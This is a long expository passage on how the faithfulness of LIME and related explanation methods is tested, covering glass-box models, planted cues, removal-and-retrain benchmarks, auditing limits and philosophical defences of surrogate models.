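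In *Through the looking glass*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) compared LIME and three other methods on 35 glass-box models trained on 14 tabular datasets. For each input, they averaged five LIME explanations and selected the features whose coefficients lay in the top 5% of the range between the smallest and the largest. They measured recall, precision (the share of selected features that the model used), and the correlation between LIME's ranking of all the features and the model's own. The table shows LIME's results averaged over the datasets.

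| Kind of model | Number of models | Precision | Recall | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 14 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Linear regression | 7 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Naive Bayes | 7 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

Much of the gap between the recall of 0.35 for trees and the 90% from 2016 comes from the selection rule. If a tree uses seven features to reach its answer and the rule selects only one, recall can't exceed 1/7. A version of SHAP that uses the tree's structure directly reached only 0.38 under the same rule.

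The rank correlation can also be low when an explanation gets everything important right. For a tree trained on the Nursery dataset, LIME had perfect precision and recall but a rank correlation of 0.27. The dataset has 27 variables. If the tree used just one of them, the other 26 would tie for last place, while LIME would put them in an arbitrary order because of sampling noise. An explanation that correctly ranked the one useful variable first would then score √(26/351), or 0.27, which matches the reported value.

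LIME did worst on Naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies the probabilities of the separate feature values. Velmurugan and colleagues blame the linear surrogate, which can raise the coefficients of unimportant features to compensate for a curve it can't fit. LIME did better on datasets made up mostly of categorical features. But part of the problem may be how they defined the correct ranking. They ranked features by the difference between a value's probabilities under the two classes, while Naive Bayes predictions depend on the ratio. A value with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01 moves the prediction far more than one with 0.9 and 0.6, yet the second has the larger difference. Even when a model is fully readable, the researcher has to decide what "important" means. Their rankings also used absolute values, so this study didn't check signs either.

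Velmurugan and colleagues warn that a good result on a simple model doesn't imply one on a complicated model. Their results support this, since LIME's precision varied by a factor of two even among simple models. In the s-LIME paper's test on criminal records, ordinary LIME found only 52% of the features that a logistic regression used. Such a failure is a serious warning, because if a method misses the features of a simple model, there is little reason to trust it on a complicated one.

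### Cues that the model must use

A second kind of test keeps the complicated model and changes its training data. The husky classifier of 2016 was an early example, but its training photographs did not force it to use the snow instead of the animals' faces, so the researchers had to check separately that it did. A later benchmark paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and assumed that models would use the background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth, Ribeiro et al., 2021) found that a model trained on those pictures could classify accurately from the background alone or from the animal alone, so nobody could say which one a correct explanation should highlight.

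To make the original content useless for predicting the label, the researchers took photographs of two similar bird species and gave each photograph a new label at random. They then altered every photograph that had received one of the two labels and left the others unchanged. A model that ignores the alteration will be right about half the time, so a model that is right more than 95% of the time must be using it.

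The researchers used five alterations: blurring the edges of the photograph, dimming its centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and stamping a small text watermark. They trained 100 networks, of which 70 passed 95% accuracy, and measured how much of each explanation fell in the region where the alteration could appear:

Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in the region / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

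Here sᵢ is the importance the explanation gives to pixel i. For LIME, each pixel takes the coefficient of its superpixel. A perfect explanation scores 100%, and a random one scores about the region's share of the image.

None of the five methods tested came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% with regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. LIME scored lower with its default settings. The paper plots LIME's scores for each alteration but doesn't give an average.

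LIME's defaults make some of these cues almost impossible to find. A superpixel in a dimmed centre stays dim when LIME fills it with its average colour. In a blurred border, the same filling removes the remaining detail, which could strengthen the cue. A watermark or a stripe of noise should be easier to find, since an average colour wipes out both. Zhou and colleagues add that if a network labels a photograph negative because it has no watermark, LIME can't reveal this, since it can only hide parts of the image and can't add a watermark. They also suggest that the segmentation algorithm may overlook a faint cue.

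Attr% also penalizes LIME heavily for small coefficients spread across the rest of the image. Suppose the cue fills one superpixel covering 2% of the image, and LIME correctly gives it a coefficient of 0.9. If sampling noise gives the rest of the image coefficients of about 0.01, the score is (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01), or 65%, even though a user who saw the top superpixel highlighted would find the cue immediately. A low Attr% therefore matters more to a person reading the whole heatmap than to one who looks only at the top few superpixels.

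Real models usually combine a cue with legitimate evidence. To imitate this, the researchers kept some of the original labels. If they kept 80% and the network is always right, it could reach at most 80% accuracy using only the bird, 100% using only the cue, and 50% by guessing. Shapley values divide the credit by averaging what each source adds to accuracy when it is added first and when it is added second. The cue adds 50 or 20 percentage points, an average of 35, and the bird adds 30 or 0, an average of 15. The cue should therefore receive at least 70% of the attribution. Many of the explanations fell outside the range calculated this way. This is a weaker objection to LIME than a missed cue, because LIME isn't designed to divide credit by Shapley's rule.

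In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues had planted weaker cues in text. Each of their ten artificial words appeared in 10% of one class's reviews and 20% of the other's in the training and validation data, but equally often in both classes of the test data. They trained pairs of random forests that were equally accurate on the validation data but at least five percentage points apart on the test data. A simulated user who distrusted any artificial word in the explanations picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method. The forests used both planted and real evidence, so they are more realistic than the bird networks, but the simulated user only had to choose between two models and didn't need to know how much either one relied on each word.

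Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, a developer train another model that must use a known cue and check that the explanations find it. The two models share an architecture and most of their data, so a success is better evidence about the real model than a success on a ten-word decision tree. But the second model has learned something different, and the test covers only the kinds of cue that somebody thought to plant. A failure is again more useful, because if LIME misses a dimmed centre in the test model, its not highlighting lighting in the real model is little evidence that the real model ignores lighting.

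### Removing the highlighted features

Removal tests need no special model, because they delete the highlighted features and query the user's own model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two scores:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here m is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, x is the input, and r is the set of highlighted words. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing everything the model relied on should lower its confidence. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the highlighted words alone should preserve the prediction.

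Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive if it contains "superb", "moving" or both, and 0.3 if it contains neither. One review contains both words.

| Highlighted words | Output without them | Output with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" and "moving" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "superb" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| two neutral words | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

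The first explanation does well on both scores. The second is sufficient but leaves out a word that could have produced the same answer. Zhou and colleagues use this kind of model to criticise tests that remove features one at a time, because whichever word is removed first appears useless and the whole effect is attributed to the second. With a very wide kernel, LIME would give each word a coefficient of 0.3, which is a fair average of the effects at those two steps but matches neither. Both scores depend only on which words are in the set, so an explanation that gave "superb" 0.5 and "moving" 0.1 would score the same.

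DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results, so that they don't have to choose a single length for the explanation. The table shows comprehensiveness for LIME, a simple gradient method, and random scores.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | LIME | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 4,761 | 0.006 | 0.046 | −0.001 |
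| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,583 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 774 | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 327 | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 0.213 | 0.077 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 28 | 0.223 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 16 | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.081 |

LIME had both the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six of the seven datasets, and the methods it beat included one based on the network's attention weights. Its comprehensiveness rose steadily as the texts got shorter, as one would expect of a method that must estimate a coefficient for every word from a limited number of samples. The models may also explain this trend, because the two datasets with the longest texts used a different and much less accurate network.

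In *Evaluating Explanations of Convolutional Neural Network Image Classifications*, Shah and Sheppard tested LIME on 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs, all of which the network had classified correctly. They kept only LIME's top superpixels from each photograph and ran the same network on what was left. It recognised 85% of the cats from a single superpixel and 95% from 25. It did much worse on dogs when given only a few superpixels, but recognised 90% of them from 25.

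The researchers suggest that dogs vary more than cats and need a longer explanation. But the same pattern would appear if the network tended to call any mostly blank picture a cat, because a cat's single superpixel would then look sufficient whatever it showed. Running the network on randomly chosen superpixels would distinguish between the two possibilities.

### Inputs the model has never seen

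A blank picture with one patch of fur and a review with half its words missing are both unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much such unfamiliar inputs reduce a network's accuracy. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

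A removal test can therefore give an explanation a high score because the removal itself disrupts the model. Wang and Wang masked pixels in the order of importance given by several methods and compared the effect with that of masking random pixels. At first, random masking lowered the network's score faster than masking by Grad-CAM's order. Random masking leaves isolated dots all over the picture, while Grad-CAM's important pixels form one patch, and scattered dots seem to disrupt a network more. Masking random pixels within Grad-CAM's most important region did more damage than either, which suggests that the shape of the mask and the content it hides both matter.

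In reply to this worry, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when replacing features lowers a trained model's confidence, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the drop. The result is a fact about that particular model, however strange the input.

They object to the test for a different reason. People expect an explanation to show what a model learned from its data, but the model's response to inputs unlike that data may depend more on chance. They give the example of a classifier trained on single words that never saw the special token used to mask a word. Every explanation then compares the model's output for a word with its output for that token, and the second output depends largely on the network's random starting values and other training settings. LIME's coefficients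 have the same weakness because they come from the same kind of input.

A well-chosen replacement can reduce the problem. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from sentences in five ways and compared how well two language models classified the results. Using a mask token, or hiding the words from the network's attention, lowered accuracy the least. For one model and dataset, deleting words outright, as LIME normally does, lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than hiding them did.

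Training the model on text with missing words helped more. The researchers added a reduced copy of every training example, keeping a random 5% to 50% of its words. The resulting models performed up to 22.9 points better on text with missing words and lost only 0.7 points of ordinary accuracy on average. LIME's comprehensiveness was lower for these models on all five datasets in the main comparison. On BoolQ, for example, it fell from 52.0 to 36.3 on a scale of 100. Some of the high scores on ordinary models thus seem to come from how badly those models handle missing words. This remedy requires training the model before explaining it, so it isn't available to someone who can only query a finished model.

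### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution to this problem, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces the pixels ranked most important, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If those pixels were important, the new network should do badly. In their tests, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels.

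Retraining makes the altered images familiar to the model, but the test then provides less information about the original model. A small experiment in the same paper compares the test with and without retraining. Only four of the data's 16 features carried information about the label. The researchers removed the other 12 first, following the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they reached the four informative features. They concluded that retraining gives the correct result.

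The test with retraining is right about the data. However, the formula that generated the data gives all 16 features a common source of noise, so a linear model has good reason to use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. If the original model did this, removing the 12 features hurt it because it was using them, and the test without retraining was right about the model.

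Zhou and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the test rejects a correct explanation. If a model uses one feature and a second feature carries the same information, a model retrained without the first can switch to the second and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide the effect of removal, and they remove pixels in several stages so that a sudden drop in accuracy will show when the last copy of the information is removed. This doesn't help much with checking an explanation of one prediction by one model.

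Shah and Sheppard trained new networks on pictures that showed only LIME's top superpixels, then tested them on full photographs. Networks trained on five superpixels per picture scored about 90% on both cats and dogs, compared with 97% for a network trained on the same pictures in full. The five superpixels therefore contained useful information about cats and dogs, but they were often not enough for the original network to recognise a dog. With sunflowers, the original network did better on 25 superpixels than on the full photographs, but networks trained on those superpixels learned to recognise sunflowers badly.

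Retraining adds distortions of its own. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If an explanation always covers the bird, for example, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the mask's shape strongly affects accuracy after retraining. They erased half of each bird photograph without using any model to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they erased scattered pixels and 28% when they erased one solid rectangle.

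They then blurred the heatmaps of several explanation methods and a few baselines. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

Neither this study nor Wang and Wang's included LIME, which hides solid patches of the image called superpixels. Together, their results suggest that LIME would probably score too high against methods that pick out scattered pixels if the model is retrained after removal, and too low if it isn't. A fair baseline for LIME is a random choice of superpixels from the same segmentation.

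Computing time is another obstacle, since ROAR needs an explanation for every training image. LIME took over 10,000 hours of computing for Shah and Sheppard's two datasets, which together had fewer than 30,000 images.

### Why the removal test is partly circular for LIME

LIME's success in removal tests is less impressive than it looks, because LIME fits its coefficients to the model's outputs on inputs with features removed. The largest coefficients go to the features whose absence lowered the output most, and the comprehensiveness test then hides those same features and checks whether the output falls. If the test uses the same replacement for hidden features as the fit, it evaluates LIME on the same kind of inputs LIME was fitted to. Gradient methods lack this advantage because they don't use the model's outputs on inputs with missing words.

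The test is only partly circular. A coefficient averages over many removals, while the test makes one particular removal, and LIME can get that one wrong if features interact strongly or samples are few. This happened on the medical trials in the ERASER benchmark, where LIME barely beat random scores. A good result therefore shows that LIME estimated the effects of removal well, but not that removal was a sensible way to find out what the model uses.

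For the model that labels reddish photographs "retro", LIME and a removal test would agree that no superpixel matters if both replaced superpixels with average colours, and that the brown horse matters if both used black. LIME's explanation would pass the test in either case without showing that the model responds to the tint of the whole picture.

Hase and colleagues' comparison shows how much of a good score comes from just querying the model on removals. They allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the model. Random search tried random sets of words, scored each set on the measure itself, and kept the best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, while LIME won seven of the ten on comprehensiveness. LIME was fitted with the same replacement for removed words that the researchers used for scoring, which should have helped it. Random search uses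 no theory of the model and produces no coefficients, so a method can score very well on this test without explaining anything beyond it.

A tester can reduce the circularity by removing features in a different way from LIME. If LIME deleted words, the tester can replace them with a mask token or with plausible words from a language model. If LIME filled superpixels with average colours, the tester can blur them or paint in realistic content. An explanation that describes only the model's reaction to LIME's method of removal should then lose most of its advantage over random features.

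The choice of fill can change the sufficiency score a lot. For the top superpixel in the husky photograph discussed earlier, filling the rest of the picture with average colours gives a score of 0.06, which is excellent, while filling it with black gives 0.74, which is very poor.

The bad score doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong, because the black patches may have confused the network. Agreement between different replacements is easier to interpret. If removing the highlighted features changes the prediction more than removing random features of the same size, and this holds under two or three quite different replacements, a quirk of any single replacement is an unlikely cause. This result applies directly to the model that the user wants explained, unlike a success on a glass-box model, a model with a planted cue or a retrained network. It still covers only the inputs tested and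 the effect of removing features. To learn what would happen if a patient's blood pressure rose by ten points, a user has to change the blood pressure and query the model again.

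## What a good fidelity score leaves open

A high fidelity score doesn't show whether a user is interpreting the coefficients correctly. Two models that respond in opposite ways to the loss of a feature can have the same LIME coefficients and the same score.

### Both superpixels or either one

The detector in the earlier examples outputs 1 only if superpixels A and B are both present. Suppose a second detector outputs 1 if either is present, as a network might if it can recognise a dog from its head or its body. The table shows both detectors and their surrogates when all four images have equal weight.

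| A | B | Both needed: detector | Both needed: surrogate | Either enough: detector | Either enough: surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| on | off | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| off | on | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| off | off | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The second detector's average output is 1 with A on and 0.5 with A off, so A's coefficient is 0.5. B's is also 0.5, and both coefficients are the same as for the first detector. Both surrogates miss every output by 0.25 and have an R² of 2/3. Yet hiding one superpixel lowers the first detector's output from 1 to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.

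Only the intercepts differ (−0.25 and 0.25), and LIME's highlighted image doesn't show them. The surrogates' outputs for the intact image would reveal the difference, since they are 0.75 and 1.25. A simpler way to tell the detectors apart is to hide A and query the model once.

A narrower kernel separates the two explanations. With Euclidean distance, as before, the coefficients for the two detectors add up to 1 at every width.

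| Kernel width σ | Both needed: each coefficient | Both needed: R² | Either enough: each coefficient | Either enough: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

As the kernel narrows further, the coefficients approach 1 for the first detector and 0 for the second. These are the correct effects of hiding a single superpixel. But a user who sees two zero coefficients for the second detector will probably conclude that neither superpixel matters, although hiding both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

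The R² columns are misleading for a different reason: the two surrogates' errors have the same size and opposite signs at every width, yet R² falls for only the second detector. It falls because that detector's output hardly varies close to the intact image, which leaves little variation to explain. At a width of 1, a reviewer who required an R² of 0.8 would accept the first explanation and reject the second, though the surrogates' errors are equally large.

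### What a highlighted feature claims

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces such problems to explanations that don't specify what highlighting a feature means. It can mean that the prediction depends on the feature, or that the feature is enough to support the prediction. The first detector's output depends on A, though A alone isn't enough to support it, while A alone is enough for the second detector, whose output doesn't depend on it.

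Removal tests therefore give conflicting results for an explanation that highlights only A. The explanation passes the comprehensiveness test, which removes A, for the first detector but fails it for the second. The sufficiency test, which keeps only A, gives the opposite results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing tests in a common form and found that they differ in which inputs they compare, which response they count as favourable, and how they combine the results. They conclude that greater precision will not settle which test is right, and that people should choose a test that suits how the explanation will be used.

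Their example comes from lending. US lenders who turn down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose them. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

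| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in the risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the record of credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't always better. If two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking treats both as having no effect.

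In LIME, the kernel width determines the same choice. If LIME switched each factor between the applicant's value and an approved applicant's, a very wide kernel would give the two interacting factors coefficients of 2, and a very narrow one would give them 4. The width would therefore determine which reasons the applicant reads, and no fidelity score can show which list the law requires or the applicant needs.

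### Different explanations with the same error

Burger's third experiment, with a random forest trained on US census records, also shows how far explanations of one real model can differ while their errors stay the same. The forest had 100 trees and used six columns: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. Burger explained its predictions for 250 people, 25 from each of ten random splits of the data.

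For each person, Burger fitted six surrogates that differed only in their samples. All six used LIME's weighting and regression, without bins. The reference surrogate used complete records drawn from the 150 most similar people in the training data. A second used a fresh draw from the same 150, to show how much the result varies by chance. Three more used the reference sample with some columns shuffled, which keeps the values in each column but breaks the links between columns. The sixth used LIME's own sampler. As before, the error for similar people comes from 50 people in unused data.

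| Samples | Mean squared error for similar people | Average error for the person explained | Top-ranked feature differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records (reference) | 0.00642 | 0.043 | – |
| Complete records, drawn again | 0.00642 | 0.044 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.00641 | 0.034 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.00658 | 0.034 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 0.034 | 20.4% |
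| LIME's own sampler | 0.01718 | 0.089 | 90.0% |

Shuffling changed the most important feature for roughly one person in six to one in five, while the error for similar people hardly changed. Some of this change in the top feature is noise, since a second draw of the same kind changed it for 8% of people. The shuffled samples gave a smaller error for the person being explained. Fidelity therefore gives no good reason to prefer one of these surrogates, although they often have different top features.

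Burger points out that neither set of coefficients has to be wrong. If the forest responds nonlinearly to its features or the features interact, different linear formulas can each describe a different aspect of its behaviour. The shuffling was also mild because the 150 people were already similar. A test for unusual records flagged 4.8% of the fully shuffled samples and 4.2% of the reference samples.

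LIME's own sampler differed much more, but the comparison doesn't show why. The sampler draws from the spread of the whole training set, whereas the other five use only people similar to the one being explained. It also draws each column separately and can produce values that no real person has. Any of these differences could explain the larger error, and the test itself favours the local samples.

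The wider range could also explain many of the changed rankings. If all 150 similar people share the applicant's marital status, a surrogate fitted to them will give that column a coefficient of zero, even if the forest relies on it heavily for the wider population. LIME's sampler varies marital status, so LIME can detect that reliance. The two explanations would then describe the forest's behavior over different ranges of people, and the 90% would not be an error rate. A fairer test of column-by-column sampling would compare LIME's sampler with complete records drawn from the whole training set.

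### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions on which researchers base their tests of faithfulness. They describe these assumptions without endorsing them.

- The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar.
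- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that the parts contribute independently.

Removal tests rely on the linearity assumption, while tests that alter the input slightly and check that the explanation stays the same rely on the prediction assumption. LIME fails the second kind of test when it bins tabular data. In the earlier example, moving a value from −0.1 to 0.1 reversed the sign of a coefficient, though the model's output barely changed.

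Fidelity relies on the model assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg use to derive the rule that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. This rule needs only the safer half of the assumption, that the same reasoning produces the same outputs. If a surrogate's outputs differ from the model's, it can't be an exact copy of the model's reasoning.

Concluding that a surrogate is faithful because its outputs match the model's assumes that the same outputs imply the same reasoning, which is often false. For example, the earlier tumour model, which uses the perimeter of cell nuclei, will agree with one that uses their radius on almost every real patient. A surrogate could therefore use the wrong measurement and still score close to 1 on real patients. Artificial samples would expose the mistake, but a surrogate that matched the model on those too could still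 reach its outputs by different steps.

LIME's surrogate also assumes linearity, but the fidelity score tests that assumption. The two detectors have an R² of 2/3 instead of 1 because A and B don't contribute independently.

### Faithfulness by degrees

Nearly every LIME explanation fails the model assumption when it is applied strictly, since a short formula rarely matches a complex model everywhere. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this kind of verdict unproductive because every explanation loses information by simplifying, so a determined researcher can always find a case where it fails. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of whether a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice.

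They suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, since a method might work well on film reviews and badly on question answering. They also suggest grading it by region of the input space, down to a single input, so that people can rely on a method where it works even if it fails elsewhere. Scores such as R² and Burger's Target-Model Skill grade by region when they are reported with the region they cover. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* grades an explanation without a surrogate, by measuring how much more accurately an observer predicts the model's output with the explanation than without it.

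A graded score suits LIME better than a yes-or-no verdict, and it makes the results of different settings comparable. But the score depends on every choice made in setting up the test. The explanations of the two detectors both score 2/3, yet both mislead a user about the effect of removing a single superpixel, which one explanation understates and the other overstates.

### What an outsider can check

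To compute these scores, a tester must be able to run the model on any input. A rejected applicant or a consumer group usually can't. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data such an outsider would need to check the explanations.

Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation, and can't choose further inputs to test. An explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple classifier that should match the model in that region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of bad explanations:

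L = Pr over x [ Pr over x′ in Rₓ ( gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) ) ≥ γ ]

Here f is the model, Rₓ is the region around case x, gₓ is the simple classifier for it, and γ is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. The inner probability is the share of cases in the region on which the classifier and the model disagree.

The answer depends mainly on λ, the probability that a random case falls in the smallest of these regions. The auditor learns about a region only from other cases inside it. If the region around one applicant covers one in a million applicants, a sample of 100,000 will usually contain nobody else from it.

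Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. For any auditing procedure, there are a model and a set of explanations for which a smaller sample gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. The proof covers models with two classes and data with at least one continuous feature. It also requires γ to be below 1/3, the tolerated errors to be below 1/48, and λ to be small compared with those tolerances. In the other direction, they describe an auditor who succeeds for every model with a sample of about

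1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. ε₁ is the tolerance on the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the tolerance on the estimated share. Auditing is therefore feasible when the regions are large.

With many features, the region where a linear explanation is accurate can contain very little of the data. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other class. If a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere disagrees with the model on less than a sixth of the cases in a ball around that point, the ball contains at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

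The lower bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't prove that every set of explanations is hard to audit. LIME also weights points gradually instead of defining a region with an edge, so an auditor would have to choose a cut-off. Its default neighbourhood for tabular data is wide, which should make auditing easier. Auditing looks difficult for images, because LIME's surrogate describes photographs with patches filled in, and a sample of ordinary photographs contains no such images. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg remark that users tend to validate LIME's explanations of images by how they look.

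Anyone who can query the model freely can avoid this limit by generating perturbed samples and running the model on them, as the moderator did with 450 queries in the earlier example. A regulator who wants to verify explanations therefore needs the right to query the model, because a set of decisions with explanations attached may not be enough.

A successful audit shows only that the simple classifiers match the model. If an explanation's region contains only the case itself, the explanation can't be wrong, but the applicant learns nothing from it beyond the decision.

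In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turned this problem into a general test, under which an explanation is informative if it rules out some behaviour of the model on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. For many methods, whether an explanation passes this test depends on what the recipient already knows about the model. If a model is smooth but its slope can change arbitrarily fast, knowing the exact slope at one input rules out nothing about its outputs on any finite set of other inputs, because the slope may be different as soon as the input changes. If the recipient also knows a limit on how fast the slope changes, the same explanation becomes informative.

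The researchers proved similar results for SHAP and for rules that hold in most but not all of a stated region. Adding any finite number of explanations doesn't help. These results apply to LIME only to the extent that it approximates a slope, but an average fidelity score has a similar weakness. A sufficiently complex model can have a high average score and still behave in any way at the few points a particular user cares about.

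This standard is strict because it counts only conclusions that are certain. A rule that holds for 95% of the cases in its region will still probably hold for a new case drawn from there. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the standard to later work. They regard local explanations as a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, but a risky basis for legal or safety decisions unless the recipient also learns how simple or stable the model is.

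### Surrogates as idealisations

Critics object that LIME's surrogate computes something different from the model and sometimes gives different outputs, so it can offer only a rationalisation. One philosophical defence is that many scientific models also differ from what they represent but still help people understand it. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules do not interact, yet learning it helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. A model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but it still helps explain how sharing could evolve.

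On this view, LIME's errors can be idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods that aid understanding. A linear formula is simple enough to follow. Setting a feature's coefficient to zero marks it as unimportant, just as the ideal gas law treats the forces between molecules as unimportant by ignoring them. Leaving out some real influences also makes others easier to see.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a post-hoc explanation as a model of a model. It notes that philosophers disagree about what idealisations are but agree that an idealisation's value can't be reduced to its accuracy. A surrogate with a lower R² can therefore be the better explanation for some purposes. For example, a three-word list may be more useful to a moderator who wouldn't read a longer, more accurate one.

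The defence answers the objection that a surrogate must work like the model, but the size of the error still matters. Physicists know when the gas law fails and have a more accurate equation for those conditions. LIME's users usually lack this knowledge. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) argues that, in general, the only way to find out where such explanations deviate from the system, and by how much, is to probe the system.

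A zero is also a less reliable flag in LIME than in physics. People who use the ideal gas law know that real molecules attract one another, so they don't mistake the law's zero attraction for a finding. LIME can give a feature a coefficient near zero because the kernel is narrow and either of two superpixels is enough for the prediction, because a patch of snow looks the same after LIME fills it with its average colour, or because a value falls in the middle bin. The user can't tell these cases from a feature that the model ignores. The comparison with science therefore supports surrogates with a measured error over a stated region, but gives little support to a highlighted photograph with no fidelity score.

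Even after its error is measured, the explanation is also still a claim only about the model. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model can't show how the phenomenon works, because the model may reach the right outcomes by a different process. They accept such explanations only as sources of hypotheses, as do Wang and colleagues in their review of business research.

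### Faithful explanations that don't help

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue in an ICML position paper that faithfulness is typically necessary for an explanation but rarely sufficient. A better R² would not improve the explanations in two of their examples. In one, the explanation names the smallest change that would reverse a decision. It may describe the model perfectly and still be useless if the change is to the applicant's age or race. In the other, a heatmap correctly highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, but it doesn't help with the diagnosis or the next step.

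The researchers allow that faithfulness may not be necessary if a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Jacovi and Goldberg's system that highlights punctuation when the model is wrong would serve such a user well. The researchers also note that summaries of a model's behaviour often give up some fidelity to be easier to use, and that whether this is worthwhile can only be judged in light of the task.

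They also complain that nobody has stated what aspect of an explanation LIME's neighbourhood setting is supposed to control. For the two detectors, the setting determines which effect of hiding a superpixel the coefficient describes, and the user can't tell which effect from the highlighted image.
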